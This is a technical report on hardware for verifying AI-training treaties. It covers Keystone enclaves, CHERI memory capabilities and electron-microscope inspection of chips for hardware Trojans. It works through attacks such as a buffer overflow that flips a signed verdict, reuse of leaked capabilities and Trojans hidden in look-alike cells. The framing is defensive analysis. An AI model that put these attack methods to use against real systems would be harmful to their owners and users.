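Sanctum needs a modified processor, but Lee, Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2019) designed Keystone to provide enclaves on existing RISC-V chips. They published the final version at the EuroSys conference in 2020, but the figures below come from the preprint.

Keystone relies on physical memory protection, an optional part of the RISC-V standard. This feature lets software in machine mode set rules for which regions of memory the operating system and applications may read, write or execute. Each core has up to 16 rules, and where two overlap, the lower-numbered one applies.

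1. At start-up, Keystone's monitor uses the first rule to close its own memory to all other software. The last rule opens the entire memory to the operating system.
2. When an application requests an enclave, the operating system picks a stretch of memory. The monitor checks that it doesn't overlap with another enclave or the monitor itself, adds a rule that closes it, and makes the other cores do the same.
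3. When a core enters the enclave, the monitor opens the enclave's memory on that core and closes everything else, except for a buffer that the enclave uses to exchange data with the outside.
4. When the enclave ends, the monitor wipes its memory and deletes its rule.

The monitor and the operating system take up one rule each, which leaves at most 14 for enclaves and their buffers. That would seriously limit a cloud company with hundreds of customers, but a treaty device might need only one or two enclaves.

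The monitor enforces the boundaries and signs the reports. Each enclave has its own runtime, a small operating system that manages the enclave's memory and serves its application, so a flaw in one runtime need not endanger other enclaves. Lee and colleagues wrote a runtime called Eyrie and adapted seL4 by changing 290 lines. When the application needs a file or a network connection, the runtime passes the request through the buffer to an ordinary program outside the enclave. That program, or the operating system beneath it, can return false answers, and Lee and colleagues assume that the runtime and the application check for this.

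*Sanctorum* (2018), which describes a lightweight security monitor, calls Keystone an independent implementation of the same concepts. The main difference is that Keystone makes several of the protections optional:

| Option | What it does | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cache partitioning | Reserves part of the shared cache while the enclave runs | From almost nothing to 128% more time, with half the cache reserved |
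| On-chip memory | Keeps the whole enclave in up to 2 megabytes of memory inside the chip | Almost nothing for programs that fit |
| Paging | Moves data that doesn't fit out to ordinary memory | A sorting program took about 125 times as long |
| Software encryption | Encrypts data that leaves the chip | The sorting program took about 269 times as long |

The first two options also depend on the processor. Lee and colleagues used features of the cache controller in a particular SiFive chip, and a processor without such features could not offer the same protection.

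Without these options, Keystone is fast. It changed the running time of three sets of processor and memory tests by less than 1%, not counting the time to create and remove the enclave. File reads and writes lost roughly 40% of their speed because all the data passes through the buffer. Nine image-recognition models ran between 3% faster and 7% slower than outside an enclave. The largest had 36.5 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is tiny by current standards.

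Creating an enclave can be slow because the monitor hashes the enclave's contents, which takes about 2 million clock cycles for each 4-kilobyte page. At 1 gigahertz, hashing the largest of the nine programs (140 megabytes) would take over a minute. Lee and colleagues attribute the slow speed to unoptimised hashing code, so faster software or a hashing circuit would help.

According to the Keystone paper, an enclave's user has to trust 12,000 to 15,000 lines of code besides the application. Keystone's own monitor accounts for only 1,600 of these, and most of the rest is start-up code, cryptography and the runtime. The paper's image-recognition programs needed about 31,000 more lines of library code. If two states audited such a system, most of the work would probably go into the program that does the checking.

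### What is missing from Keystone, and who still maintains it

Lee and colleagues only simulated the root of trust and the hardware source of random numbers. Their threat model assumes that the memory-protection circuit and the monitor contain no bugs. *Verifying RISC-V Physical Memory Protection* (2022) tests part of that assumption with a formal proof that the rule-checking circuit in Rocket Chip, an open RISC-V design, meets its specification. The paper presents this as a first step towards verifying the components that Keystone relies on.

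Keystone was later ported to CVA6, another open RISC-V core, but the published CVA6 code also lacks a root of trust. According to Keystone's instructions, users have to write one into the core's read-only memory themselves. A security chip such as OpenTitan could hold the keys and check the monitor, although somebody would have to design its connection to the processor.

Keystone appears to be only lightly maintained. A June 2026 copy of its *Getting Started* guide still gives the version as 0.X, warns that the software is neither formally verified nor mature, and recommends it only for research. According to *Keystone Enclave (QEMU + HiFive Unleashed)*, a page in the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, developers had last updated the code in March 2025, when 114 reported issues were open. They may have resumed work since.

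Keystone's home page lists no uses after 2020, and the only industrial one is a prototype that an engineer from the disk maker Seagate presented that year. Researchers still work with the design. *HPCCFA* (2026), for example, describes Keystone's attestation and proposes using a processor's performance counters as evidence of the path a program takes while it runs. Keystone's own attestation covers only the code that the enclave starts with.

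Neither design seems to be part of a commercial product. Sanctum's published results come from simulations and FPGAs. Keystone has run on a commercial chip, the SiFive FU540, but SiFive did not design that chip for Keystone. Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026) report in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* that RISC-V enclaves are becoming more common in cars and connected devices. They consider the supporting software immature, especially for updating enclaves and moving them between machines.

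### A checking program on the Prover's server

Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10^26 operations. The Prover keeps a log of its runs and treats their number and size as secret. Every month it gives the Verifier a hash of the log. The Verifier now wants to know whether any run exceeded the limit, and both states have agreed on a short program that answers yes or no. On a finished version of Keystone, with a real root of trust, the check would go like this:

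1. Each state compiles the program, the runtime and the monitor from the same source code and computes their hashes on its own computers. Keystone's tools can compute the enclave's hash without a RISC-V machine. The two states compare results and agree on a list.
2. The Prover's server starts. The root of trust hashes the monitor, creates a new attestation key for it, and signs the hash and the new public key with the processor's secret key.
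3. The Prover's operating system loads the program and asks for an enclave. The monitor closes that memory to the operating system and hashes what is in it.
4. The Verifier sends a random number, and the Prover passes it to the program.
5. The program reads the log through the buffer, one piece at a time. It copies each piece into the enclave before using it, because the operating system could otherwise swap the piece after the program had hashed it. It adds the piece to a running hash and checks the size of each run.
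6. The program gives the monitor its answer, the log's hash and the random number. The monitor signs these together with the program's hash.

The report is in plain text, so the Prover can read it before sending it on.

The monitor signs the report with its attestation key. The processor's key certifies the monitor's key, and the manufacturer certifies the processor's key. In Sanctum, the signing enclave uses the monitor's key to sign for the monitor, but the chain of certificates is otherwise the same. Neither the Prover nor the Verifier signs anything. However, if the manufacturer belongs to the Prover's state, the Verifier is still relying on the Prover.

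| Claim | Can the Verifier confirm it? | Can the Prover confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agreed program and monitor ran | Yes, if the manufacturer is honest and the processor's key is still secret | Yes, it loaded them itself |
| The program read the log that the Prover had committed to | Yes, the hashes match | Yes |
| The log lists every run | No, this needs other evidence, such as guards on the accelerators | It already knows |
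| Only the answer left the building | It has no need to | Yes, if it controls the server's connections and has checked the program |
| Nobody changed the program's memory while it ran | Only if the attacker used software | It already knows |

The Prover can still refuse to run the program, so the treaty would have to say what happens when a report fails to arrive.

### Someone who holds the machine

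The Prover has no reason to read the enclave's memory in this example, because the log is its own. But it might want to change the memory so that the program adds up the wrong numbers or gives the wrong answer. The report would still show the right hash, because the monitor hashed the program before it ran.

A hostile operating system cannot do this in either design, but a person with access to the circuit board might. Most computers keep their main memory in separate chips, and data travels to and from the processor along wires on the board. The papers assume different things about who can reach those wires:

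| Design | Attackers it is meant to stop | Assumptions about a person holding the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctum, 2016 | A hostile operating system, hostile enclaves, devices that read memory, software that times the cache | They cannot lie about which monitor started. Sanctum does not address physical attacks, including measurements of power use |
| Sanctum's secure boot, 2018 | A manufacturer that tries to learn the keys | Only the processor can reach the memory |
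| MI6 | A hostile operating system and all practical software attacks | The attacker uses only software |
| Keystone without options | A hostile operating system that reads memory or watches page requests | They do not tamper with signals outside the chip |
| Keystone with options | The same, plus software that times the cache and a person who intercepts signals outside the chip | They do not open the chip's package |

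Lee and colleagues tell users to avoid out-of-order processors because Keystone has no meaningful defence against speculative execution attacks. In Sanctum's threat model, Costan and colleagues exclude software attacks that exploit hardware faults, such as repeated memory accesses that flip neighbouring bits.

Costan and colleagues, and later Lebedev and colleagues, suggest protecting Sanctum against physical attacks by encrypting the data that leaves the processor, as some earlier designs did. Hiding the pattern of memory accesses as well would slow the machine much more.

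Keystone has an optional defense against physical attacks, but it was incomplete when Lee and colleagues wrote their paper. The encryption worked, but the check that nobody had altered the data was only partly implemented. The log-checking program needs that check more than it needs encryption, because the Prover wants to alter the data rather than read it.

A small program can avoid the problem by using only memory on the chip. The log checker needs to store only a running hash, the largest run so far and one piece of the log, which would easily fit in 2 megabytes. If someone altered the log on its way in, the hash would not match. The monitor would also have to run from on-chip memory. It is smaller than 150 kilobytes, but moving it there requires a change to the start-up code that Lee and colleagues had proposed but not implemented. A check that involves running an AI model would be too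 large for on-chip memory.

Commercial enclaves are not a safe alternative, because academic researchers with physical access to the machines broke several current ones in 2025. Even if no secrets ever left the processor, a state could open the chip's package, and none of these papers claims its design would prevent that, so the server would also need a tamper-responsive casing.

### The six questions for open enclaves

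1. Is the whole design public? The monitors, the runtimes and Sanctum's extra circuits are, and so are several RISC-V cores that could run them. But Lee and colleagues took most of their measurements on the FU540, whose design is closed. An open monitor on a closed processor leaves the Verifier with the same doubts it would have about Intel.

2. Can anyone show that the chip matches the design? There is no commercial Sanctum chip to compare. A simple in-order core would be easier to scan than a modern server processor, and inspectors could also load an open core onto an FPGA, as Lebedev and colleagues did. A hidden second processor matters less here than in the Caliptra case, because the Verifier relies on the answer of one program and not on a record of everything the chip did. Inspectors would still have to rule out a hidden route into the enclave's memory.

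3. Who holds the keys? The chip creates the attestation keys, and the manufacturer certifies the processor. In Keystone, whoever operates the server chooses the monitor, which in this case is the Prover. The Verifier cannot prevent a change of monitor, but it would see a new hash in the next report. Updates would need planning, since each new version means another agreed hash. In Sanctum, a new monitor also cannot decrypt what the old one stored, because the storage key depends on the monitor's hash.

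4. Does it withstand the party that owns the machine? It does if the owner attacks only with software, provided the processor suits the design. Against an owner with laboratory equipment, Sanctum offers almost nothing, and Keystone offers a partial defence for programs small enough to stay on the chip.

5. Can it see the relevant data and keep up? An enclave sees only what the outside world hands it. It can check a log or a sample of stored traffic, but it cannot tell whether the Prover left something out. Keystone runs each enclave on a single core and loses about 40% of its file speed, which is tolerable for an occasional audit and far too slow for the traffic of an accelerator.

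6. Would both states accept it? RISC-V is an open standard, so each state could build its own processor and run the same program on both. The origins of the code might worry Beijing less than those of a commercial product would, although American government agencies paid for some of the work. Lee and colleagues acknowledge money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and their list of industrial sponsors includes both Nvidia and Huawei. The software's immaturity is likely to be a bigger obstacle, since neither government would rest a treaty on code whose own developers recommend it only for research.

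## CHERI: hardware that limits what each pointer can reach

An enclave protects a program from the operating system but not from bugs in the program itself. If the code that checks the Prover's log contains an ordinary bug, the Prover may be able to exploit it just by putting unusual data in the log. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) changes the processor so that many such bugs halt the program instead of giving an attacker control of it. The University of Cambridge and SRI International, an American research institute, began the project in 2010, building on an idea from the 1970s.

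### How a long name could change a verdict

C and C++ programs find their data through pointers. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is just a number that gives a memory address, and the processor has no record of where the data at that address ends.

Suppose a reporting device reads a log of training runs. Guards on the accelerators write the log, so the Prover cannot omit a run, but it can choose each run's name. The checking program sets aside 64 bytes for a name, at addresses 1000 to 1063. The byte at address 1064 holds the verdict, which the program changes from 0 to 1 when it finds a run above the limit. For each entry, the program copies as many bytes as the name length recorded in the log. The programmer forgot to check that this length is at most 64.

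The Prover carries out a forbidden run and then a small legal one with a 65-byte name whose last byte is 0. The program finds the forbidden run and sets the verdict to 1. It then copies the long name, and the last byte overwrites the verdict at address 1064, changing it back to 0. The device signs a report that the Prover has complied. Attestation does not detect this because the program's code is unchanged and still matches the approved hash.

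Programmers call this a buffer overflow. A longer name might also overwrite the address where the program should continue after copying, and the Prover could then control a device that holds a signing key. Similar errors leak data. Moore (2025), in *About CHERI*, gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. An attacker sent a server a short message, claimed it was long, and asked the server to repeat it. The server filled the difference with whatever was next in its memory. Moore also cites Microsoft's finding that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it catalogued each year from 2006 to 2018 were memory-safety problems.

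### What a capability contains

CHERI replaces the plain number with a capability. Watson, Moore and colleagues (2019), in *An Introduction to CHERI*, describe its parts:

- The address is the same number that an ordinary pointer holds.
- The bounds give the lowest and highest addresses that the capability can reach.
- The permissions state whether the program may use it to read data, write data or run instructions.
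- The object type shows whether the capability is sealed, which means that nobody can use or change it for the moment.

On a 64-bit processor, all this fits into 128 bits, twice the size of an ordinary pointer. An address and two bounds would normally take 192 bits, but a pointer usually points inside or close to its own data, so the three numbers share most of their leading digits and CHERI can compress the bounds. The compressed bounds are exact for small blocks of memory, but large blocks have to start and end on rounder addresses.

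The hardware also keeps a one-bit validity tag for every 16 bytes of memory. The tag has no address, so no program can write to it directly. If a program writes ordinary data over any part of a stored capability, the processor clears the tag. The capability is then only data, and any attempt to use it as a pointer fails.

Programs can make new capabilities only from existing ones, and the rights can never grow. When the processor starts, it gives the firmware capabilities for all of memory. The firmware passes narrower ones to the bootloader, which narrows them again for the operating system, and so on down to a capability for a single 64-byte buffer. An instruction that would widen the bounds produces a capability with no tag.

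Sealing allows a controlled exception to this rule. A program can hold a sealed capability and pass it on, but it cannot read memory through it. A special jump instruction takes two sealed capabilities, one for code and one for data, and checks that their object types match. It then unseals both and starts the code at its fixed entry point. The caller can start a service that has access to secret data without gaining that access.

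### The same attack on a CHERI processor

1. The program sets aside the 64 bytes, and code that the compiler inserted derives a capability with bounds 1000 to 1063 and permission to read and write data.
2. The program copies the long name. For every byte, the processor checks that the capability has its tag, is not sealed, permits writing and covers the address.
3. The 65th byte is meant for address 1064, which is outside the bounds. The processor raises an exception before it writes anything, and the verdict stays at 1.

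The Prover could try hiding 16 bytes in the log that look exactly like a capability for address 1064. These bytes would arrive as data, without a tag, so the program could not use them as a pointer.

But the result depends on how the programmer arranged the data. If the name and the verdict are two fields of one larger structure, the capability may cover the whole structure, in which case the overflow would succeed. Microsoft researchers Joly and Amar (2021) note in *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* that protecting the fields of a structure from each other requires a special compiler setting. Inspectors reviewing the checking program would therefore have to review the compiler settings too.

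The exception also stops the program, and the Prover can trigger it whenever it likes, so the treaty's rule for missing reports would have to cover this case too.

### Separating the rule-checker from the Prover's data

Capabilities can also divide one program into compartments. Code in a compartment can reach only the memory that its own capabilities lead to, even if an attacker takes complete control of that code. Operating systems already separate programs, but only in whole pages of memory, and they slow down as the number of separate programs and the traffic between them grow. With capabilities, compartments can share a single buffer and nothing else.

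CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small devices, works this way in its network software. CHERIoT's *CHERI Myths* (2024), a post by one of CHERI's developers, explains how the compartment that handles encryption asks another compartment to fetch network data. The encryption compartment passes a capability that covers only part of its own buffer, permits writing but not reading, and cannot be kept after the call ends. The network compartment therefore cannot read old messages in the buffer or access it later. If a memory error occurs in the network code, only that compartment restarts.

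A reporting device could use the same method to separate the code that handles the Prover's data from the code that applies the treaty's rules:

| Compartment | What it can reach | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Reader, which takes the Prover's log apart | The log, to read; a table of run sizes, to write | The verdict, the signing key, the network port |
| Checker, which applies the Verifier's rules | The table of run sizes, to read; the verdict, to write | The names and other details in the log, the signing key, the network port |
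| Signer | The verdict, the signing key, the network port | The log, the table of run sizes |

Errors are most likely in the reader, because it handles text that the Prover can choose. An overflow there could no longer overwrite the verdict. The Prover also benefits, because the Verifier could write the checker without gaining access to the rest of the log or the network port. CHERIoT's developers supply a tool that lists, for each compartment in a firmware image, the functions it can call in other compartments and the shared data and hardware it can use. Both states could run the tool on the image whose hash appears in the attestation report.

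The compartments do not guarantee that the reader's figures are correct. If the Prover takes control of the reader, it can write false run sizes into the table, and the checker will apply the rules to them. To catch this, each state could write its own reader, and the checker could compare the two tables. Capabilities also do not hide timing, so a malicious checker might still signal to the Verifier by delaying its answer. To prevent that, the Prover would need something like the re-timing stage in Cankaya and colleagues' gateway.

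Capabilities might have prevented the unchecked-address bug that MacDonald and colleagues described in Caliptra. If the firmware had accepted only capabilities, an unprivileged program would have had to supply a valid one for the memory it wanted, and it could not have created one itself.

The code that enforces CHERIoT's compartments is about 300 instructions long, while the monitors of Sanctum and Keystone have thousands of lines. This comparison slightly understates how much of CHERIoT's code must be correct, because it leaves out the allocator, which hands out memory and sets the bounds on pointers to it.

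### How many bugs CHERI would stop

Most of the evidence comes from researchers judging which known bugs CHERI would have blocked. Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020), in *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, did this at Microsoft for every memory-safety vulnerability reported to the company in 2019. They concluded that CHERI would have stopped at least two thirds of them, but only in combination with other protections.

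Most of the remaining difficulty comes from pointers that outlast a program's right to use the memory they point to. When one part of a program frees memory, the allocator can give it to another part. If the first part still holds its old pointer, it can read or change the second part's data, because the old capability has a valid tag and correct bounds and so passes the basic checks. CHERI systems deal with this by revocation, in which the allocator quarantines freed memory while the system finds and invalidates old capabilities that point to it. The tags make the search exact because they distinguish capabilities from data that merely resembles them.

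Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) gives separate figures with and without this protection. Li, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Utah made a similar estimate for operating-system kernels in *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (2025), with at least two people classifying each bug.

| Bugs examined | Blocked without revocation | Blocked with revocation |
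|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft in 2019 (Microsoft) | About 43%, with existing protections | Almost 70% |
| 439 vulnerabilities in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels (Li and colleagues) | 35% | 61% |
| Linux device-driver vulnerabilities from an earlier study (Li and colleagues) | 38% | 70% |

The Utah figures deserve more weight because Microsoft was developing its own CHERI processor. They are also less encouraging in practice, because the FreeBSD kernel adapted for CHERI does not yet have revocation, and Li and colleagues doubt whether revocation can be made fast enough for kernels. Work to make this kind of protection complete and efficient continues in two research designs, *FRESCO* (2026) and *PoisonCap* (2026).

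A checking program is a much easier case than a kernel because it can reserve all its memory at the start and never free any. This removes most of the errors that revocation is meant to catch. The program's developers would still have to watch for temporary data left behind after a function ends, because existing revocation schemes don't cover it.

Joly and Amar deliberately added an error of this kind to the JavaScript engine of a web browser running on a simulated CHERI processor, to show how an attacker could exploit it. They could not forge pointers, so they copied valid capabilities that the program had left in its working memory, followed them to a system function that runs commands, and made the program call it. The attack worked, but it took far more effort than an ordinary one.

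### What the proofs cover

Watson and colleagues wrote the rules for CHERI's instructions in a formal language that software can translate into documentation, simulators and mathematical definitions. They then used Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove several properties of the first CHERI instruction set. The most useful property for a treaty is that, whatever instructions a program runs, it cannot gain access to more memory than its starting capabilities allow until it hands control to another compartment. The proof therefore covers hostile code that nobody has inspected.

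Researchers later proved security properties of Morello, Arm's CHERI prototype, in 2022 according to a University of Cambridge list. Like the proofs about Sanctum, these apply to a model, here of the instruction set, and not to a working processor. CHERIoT's developers also formally verified the implementation of the core, which gives some assurance that the circuit design follows the rules. None of this work covers the netlist, the layout or the finished chip.

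### Morello, CHERIoT and the first products

Arm built Morello to test whether CHERI works in a fast processor. Watson, Chisnall and colleagues (2024) report in *CHERI* that Morello adds capabilities to the Neoverse N1, a design that cloud companies use widely, and that Arm had it manufactured on a 7-nanometre process. Developers have adapted close to 100 million lines of C and C++ code to CHERI. In one large collection of desktop software, they had to change only 0.02% of the lines and recompile the rest. Li and colleagues found that adapting the core of the FreeBSD kernel took seven months.

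The processor checks each capability while it calculates the address, so the check need not add much delay. The larger overhead comes from pointers doubling in size. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) measured Morello's performance on database work and concluded that programs with many pointers effectively lose half their cache. A log checker that mostly handles numbers and text would lose much less.

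CHERIoT comes closer to what a verification chip needs. Microsoft built it by extending Ibex, the small processor core that OpenTitan also uses. Microsoft released the design in February 2023 and published a paper on it that year. CHERIoT's capabilities take 64 bits instead of 128 because Ibex is a 32-bit processor. Its memory is small enough that the system can search it often for old capabilities, and the tags stay in on-chip memory.

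Commercial chips have arrived more slowly than CHERI's developers expected. In 2024 Watson, Chisnall and colleagues wrote that SCI Semiconductor, a British company, expected to ship CHERIoT chips from late that year. Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had made its first devices and taken orders worth over £2 million. It had also won British government contracts worth £7.7 million, much more than its commercial orders.

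Codasip, a processor designer, is selling its low-end RISC-V business to focus on CHERI (Cox, 2026, *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business*). Wind River, which makes operating systems for safety-critical equipment, has a British government contract to move its software to CHERI processors based on RISC-V (Wind River, 2026).

In July 2026 OpenTitan (2026) announced that its next separate security chip, Earl Grey 2, would include CHERIoT's protections as an optional mode in the Ibex core. Design work will continue through the first half of 2027. Customers with certified software can leave the protections off, so a Verifier would have to confirm that the approved firmware uses them.

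A common standard would help each state buy a compatible processor from its own suppliers. The slides *CHERI and Morello* describe CHERIoT as a candidate for a RISC-V standard for small devices. *Progress of CHERI* (Watson 2025) lists standards work with RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set, among the main tasks of Cambridge's CHERI Research Centre. The British government has funded the centre since it opened in April 2025, with further money from DARPA, Arm, Google and Codasip.

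### Would a safer language or a proof be enough?

Some programming languages, such as Rust, prevent most memory errors without special hardware. The compiler rejects many faulty programs before they run. Li and colleagues estimate that Rust would have blocked 84% of the device-driver bugs, compared with 70% for CHERI with revocation. The checking program for a treaty would be new and short, so developers could write it in Rust, or prove it correct, and run it on an ordinary processor instead of CHERI hardware.

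CHERI's developers have several replies, but not all of them apply here. Their main economic argument is that rewriting the world's open-source C and C++, at least ten billion lines, would cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more. That doesn't matter to two governments with a few thousand lines to write. *CHERI Myths* also concedes that Rust gives a stronger guarantee in one respect, because it forces programmers to fix an error before release, whereas CHERI only limits the damage when the error occurs.

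The argument about malicious suppliers is much stronger. Rust lets programmers switch off its checks in marked sections, and some code, such as a memory allocator, has to do this. One research project found 264 memory-safety bugs in published Rust packages. Those were accidents, but another project showed how to cause any kind of memory error in Rust without a marked section, and a rival state might do this deliberately. Rust protects a program only if the compiler and every part of the program are trustworthy. By contrast, CHERIoT's *Frequently asked questions* explains that code in one compartment does not need to trust the compiler that produced the code in another. That suits a device on which two hostile governments each supply part of the software.

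Formal proof has a similar limit. It shows only that a program has the chosen properties if certain assumptions hold. One assumption is usually that no other code on the machine can alter the program's memory, which CHERI can help ensure. A checker with both a proof and its own compartment would be safer than a checker with only one of them.

Cheaper hardware protections often depend on an attacker guessing wrong. CHERIoT's *I do not care about memory safety* (2025) criticises memory tagging, which gives each pointer a 4-bit number that must match the memory it reaches. An attacker who has to fake three pointers succeeds on average once in 4,096 attempts. That may deter a criminal who gets one try at each victim, but a Prover attacking a machine in its own building can repeat the attempt, and would have a 63% chance of success after 4,096 independent tries.

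### The six questions

CHERI is a processor feature, not a complete device. It provides no root of trust, device key or attestation, and it does not show how a factory made the chip. It would have to work inside something like OpenTitan, which supplies the first three.

1. Is the whole design public? The instruction set, the formal model and the CHERIoT core are. Morello builds on a commercial Arm processor. A company that makes a CHERIoT chip can add private parts around the public core, as Nuvoton does with OpenTitan.

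2. Can anyone show that the chip matches the design? CHERI doesn't help with this, and it gives a saboteur an attractive target. A Trojan that treats a single untagged value as tagged, after a secret trigger, would defeat every protection described above. Inspectors would have to examine the circuits that store and check tags with special care.

3. Who holds the keys? CHERI has none. But the first firmware to run receives capabilities for the whole of memory, so whoever approves that firmware controls everything after it. On Earl Grey 2, this would presumably be the Creator.

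4. Does it withstand the party that owns the machine? It gives good protection against an owner who feeds the device malicious data, which is the cheapest attack available to the Prover. Against laboratory equipment it offers little. Large processors may keep tags in separate memory chips, where someone with access to the circuit board might alter them. CHERIoT avoids this by keeping them on the chip, but a laser that flips one tag could still turn data into a pointer. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) studies this type of attack by emulation. Resistance to side channels is likewise a matter for separate research extensions.

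5. Can it see the relevant data and keep up? It sees nothing by itself, and it makes a chip safer without making it faster, so OpenTitan's speed limits would remain.

6. Would both states accept it? Both could read the design, rerun the proofs and build their own processors. The money comes largely from the British government and the Pentagon's research agency, and Beijing would notice that. It may matter less than with other designs, because CHERI requires no state to trust a foreign company's keys. A state that distrusts the other side's software has more to gain from it than one that trusts its own suppliers.

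## Checking that a manufactured chip matches its published design

Two governments could read every line of OpenTitan, rerun the proofs about CHERI and still not know what the chip on the Prover's circuit board contains. In their 2019 talk *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware*, Huang, Cross and Marble argue that a published design is necessary but far from sufficient for trusting a chip. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, has since worked on ways to inspect chips without destroying them.

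### There is no hash function for hardware

Someone who downloads an open-source program can hash the file and compare the hash with those that other people got by compiling the public code themselves. The check is most useful just before the program runs, because an intruder could change the file between the check and the launch. Programmers call this gap a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Secure boot narrows it by checking each program immediately before starting it.

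A chip can't be checked by computing its hash, as a software file can. A laboratory normally has to take a chip apart to see all its transistors and wires, so the chip it examines is not the one the owner uses. Huang once had a thousand robot controllers made, and about 3% failed their tests. On the faulty boards, someone had burned off the marking that identified the main chip as an engineering sample and mixed these chips in with good ones. Huang noticed only because the boards failed their tests, which a saboteur's chips would pass.

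Even if the factory is trustworthy, someone could tamper with the chip in transit. Huang and colleagues refer to documented cases in which the US National Security Agency intercepted Cisco equipment on its way to customers and added implants. A device used to verify a treaty would therefore need to be guarded from the factory to the data centre, or checked again on arrival.

In the abstract of the talk, the three write that "open source hardware is precisely as trustworthy as closed source hardware". That is too strong for treaty verification, because a laboratory can compare the silicon with a published design. Without that reference, inspectors scanning a chip would see millions of transistors and could not tell which ones do not belong.

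### From the silicon back to the code

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors would have to check separately that the silicon matches the layout the designers say they sent to the factory and that this layout contains the published circuit and nothing else.

Laboratories already compare manufactured chips with layouts when they investigate faults or suspected patent infringement. They remove a chip's layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. In *How idea stealers tick*, an interview published by the German computer-security research group CASA, Steffen Becker says that a chip of one square millimetre can hold several hundred thousand logic gates and have up to 20 layers, each requiring several hundred or several thousand pictures. Baker and colleagues cite a figure of up to 100 layers for modern chips.

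One proposed way for a Verifier to save time is to take as many copies of the chip as it has layers, strip each copy down to a different layer, and photograph them all at once. This works well if all the copies are identical. If only some chips contain a Trojan, and it shows in only one layer, the laboratory will miss it unless it examines that layer on one of the affected chips.

To compare the layout with the code, software identifies the cells in the layout, traces the wires between them and writes out the resulting netlist. Another program then tests whether this netlist behaves as the RTL describes. Chip designers routinely run such checks to catch their own mistakes. For two states that distrust each other, one advantage over repeating the whole design process is that they don't have to trust the original design software, since each can write its own checking program. A mathematical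 equivalence test also covers every possible input, so it can expose a circuit that activates only on a trigger too long for random tests to hit.

Such a test assumes the RTL is correct, so it would miss a Trojan that was there from the start. It also covers only digital logic, not added analog circuits. The industry's tools start from the designer's files, whereas a treaty inspector may have only photographs. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout with its design code as an open research problem.

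Both comparisons depend on information from the foundry. The checking programs do not examine the inside of each standard cell and rely on the foundry's description of what it does. The foundry may also supply large parts of the layout. According to Huang, designers leave blank areas for memories, which the foundry fills in shortly before production because dense memory designs are valuable trade secrets. Read-only memory, analog circuits and the fuses that store keys usually come as closed blocks too, much as in OpenTitan, so inspectors would have no design to compare those areas against.

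Even an honest factory doesn't reproduce a layout exactly. It splits the pattern for one layer across several masks, adjusts the shapes to compensate for optical effects, and repairs defects on the finished masks. The inspectors' software has to allow for these changes while still detecting sabotage.

Some foundries have published open manufacturing kits, which contain the cell designs and process rules that are normally confidential. The best known is SkyWater's kit for its 130-nanometre process. (The number labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean smaller transistors.) With an open kit, a treaty project could publish its whole layout, and both states could work out for themselves what every cell does. The kit would not show what the factory did with the files, and Huang describes that stage as opaque. Open kits also tend to be for older processes, which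 make slower chips. For a device that only signs reports, this could be a good trade, because larger transistors are easier to photograph.

### Forty planted changes

The best public evidence on comparing manufactured chips with their layouts comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented in 2023. They studied four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre generations and split into two teams to reduce bias.

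The red team edited copies of the layout files instead of tampering with the chips, so each genuine chip differed from its supposed layout in ten random places. In four of these places, the chip had a working logic cell where the layout showed filler, the inactive cells that occupy gaps in the design. In the other six, the chip had a different logic cell from the one in the layout. The forty changes affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells.

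The blue team then had to find them:

1. It milled and etched away the silicon from the underside of each chip until the lowest layer, where the transistors are, became visible from behind.
2. It photographed this layer in an electron microscope and joined the pictures together.
3. It lined up the joined picture with the layout and cut out a small picture of every cell.
4. To find added cells, its software looked for vias in the filler. Vias are small vertical metal connections that show up as bright dots, and logic cells have them.
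5. To find replaced cells, it compared each picture with a reference picture of the cell that the layout named.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area inspected (mm²) | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
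| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Ruhr University Bochum reported in *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) that 37 of 40 manipulations were detected. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, the newest technology tested, where 7 of 10 were detected. The false alarms matter less, because a person spending a minute on each of the 360 suspicious cells on that chip could check them all in six hours. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms.

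The experiment supports the claim that a university group could check every logic cell on a small security chip from the older process generations in under three days of machine time, not counting preparation. This does not extend to AI accelerators. At the 28-nanometre rate, one microscope would take almost three and a half years to image the lowest layer of an 800-square-millimetre accelerator, and the transistors would be much smaller than any in the experiment.

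The photographs also show only the lowest layer, so this method would miss a wire that a saboteur rerouted higher up while leaving every cell in place. And the red team chose its replacements at random. If a scan misses each replaced cell half the time, and a Trojan needs three of them, the scan will miss all three only one time in eight. A saboteur who knows which cells look alike will escape detection much more often.

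### Cells that look the same

Three years later, Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the same photographs in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* to find out why the blue team had missed those cells. A laboratory could fix blurred pictures fairly cheaply by buying a better microscope, but that may not help if the cells themselves look the same.

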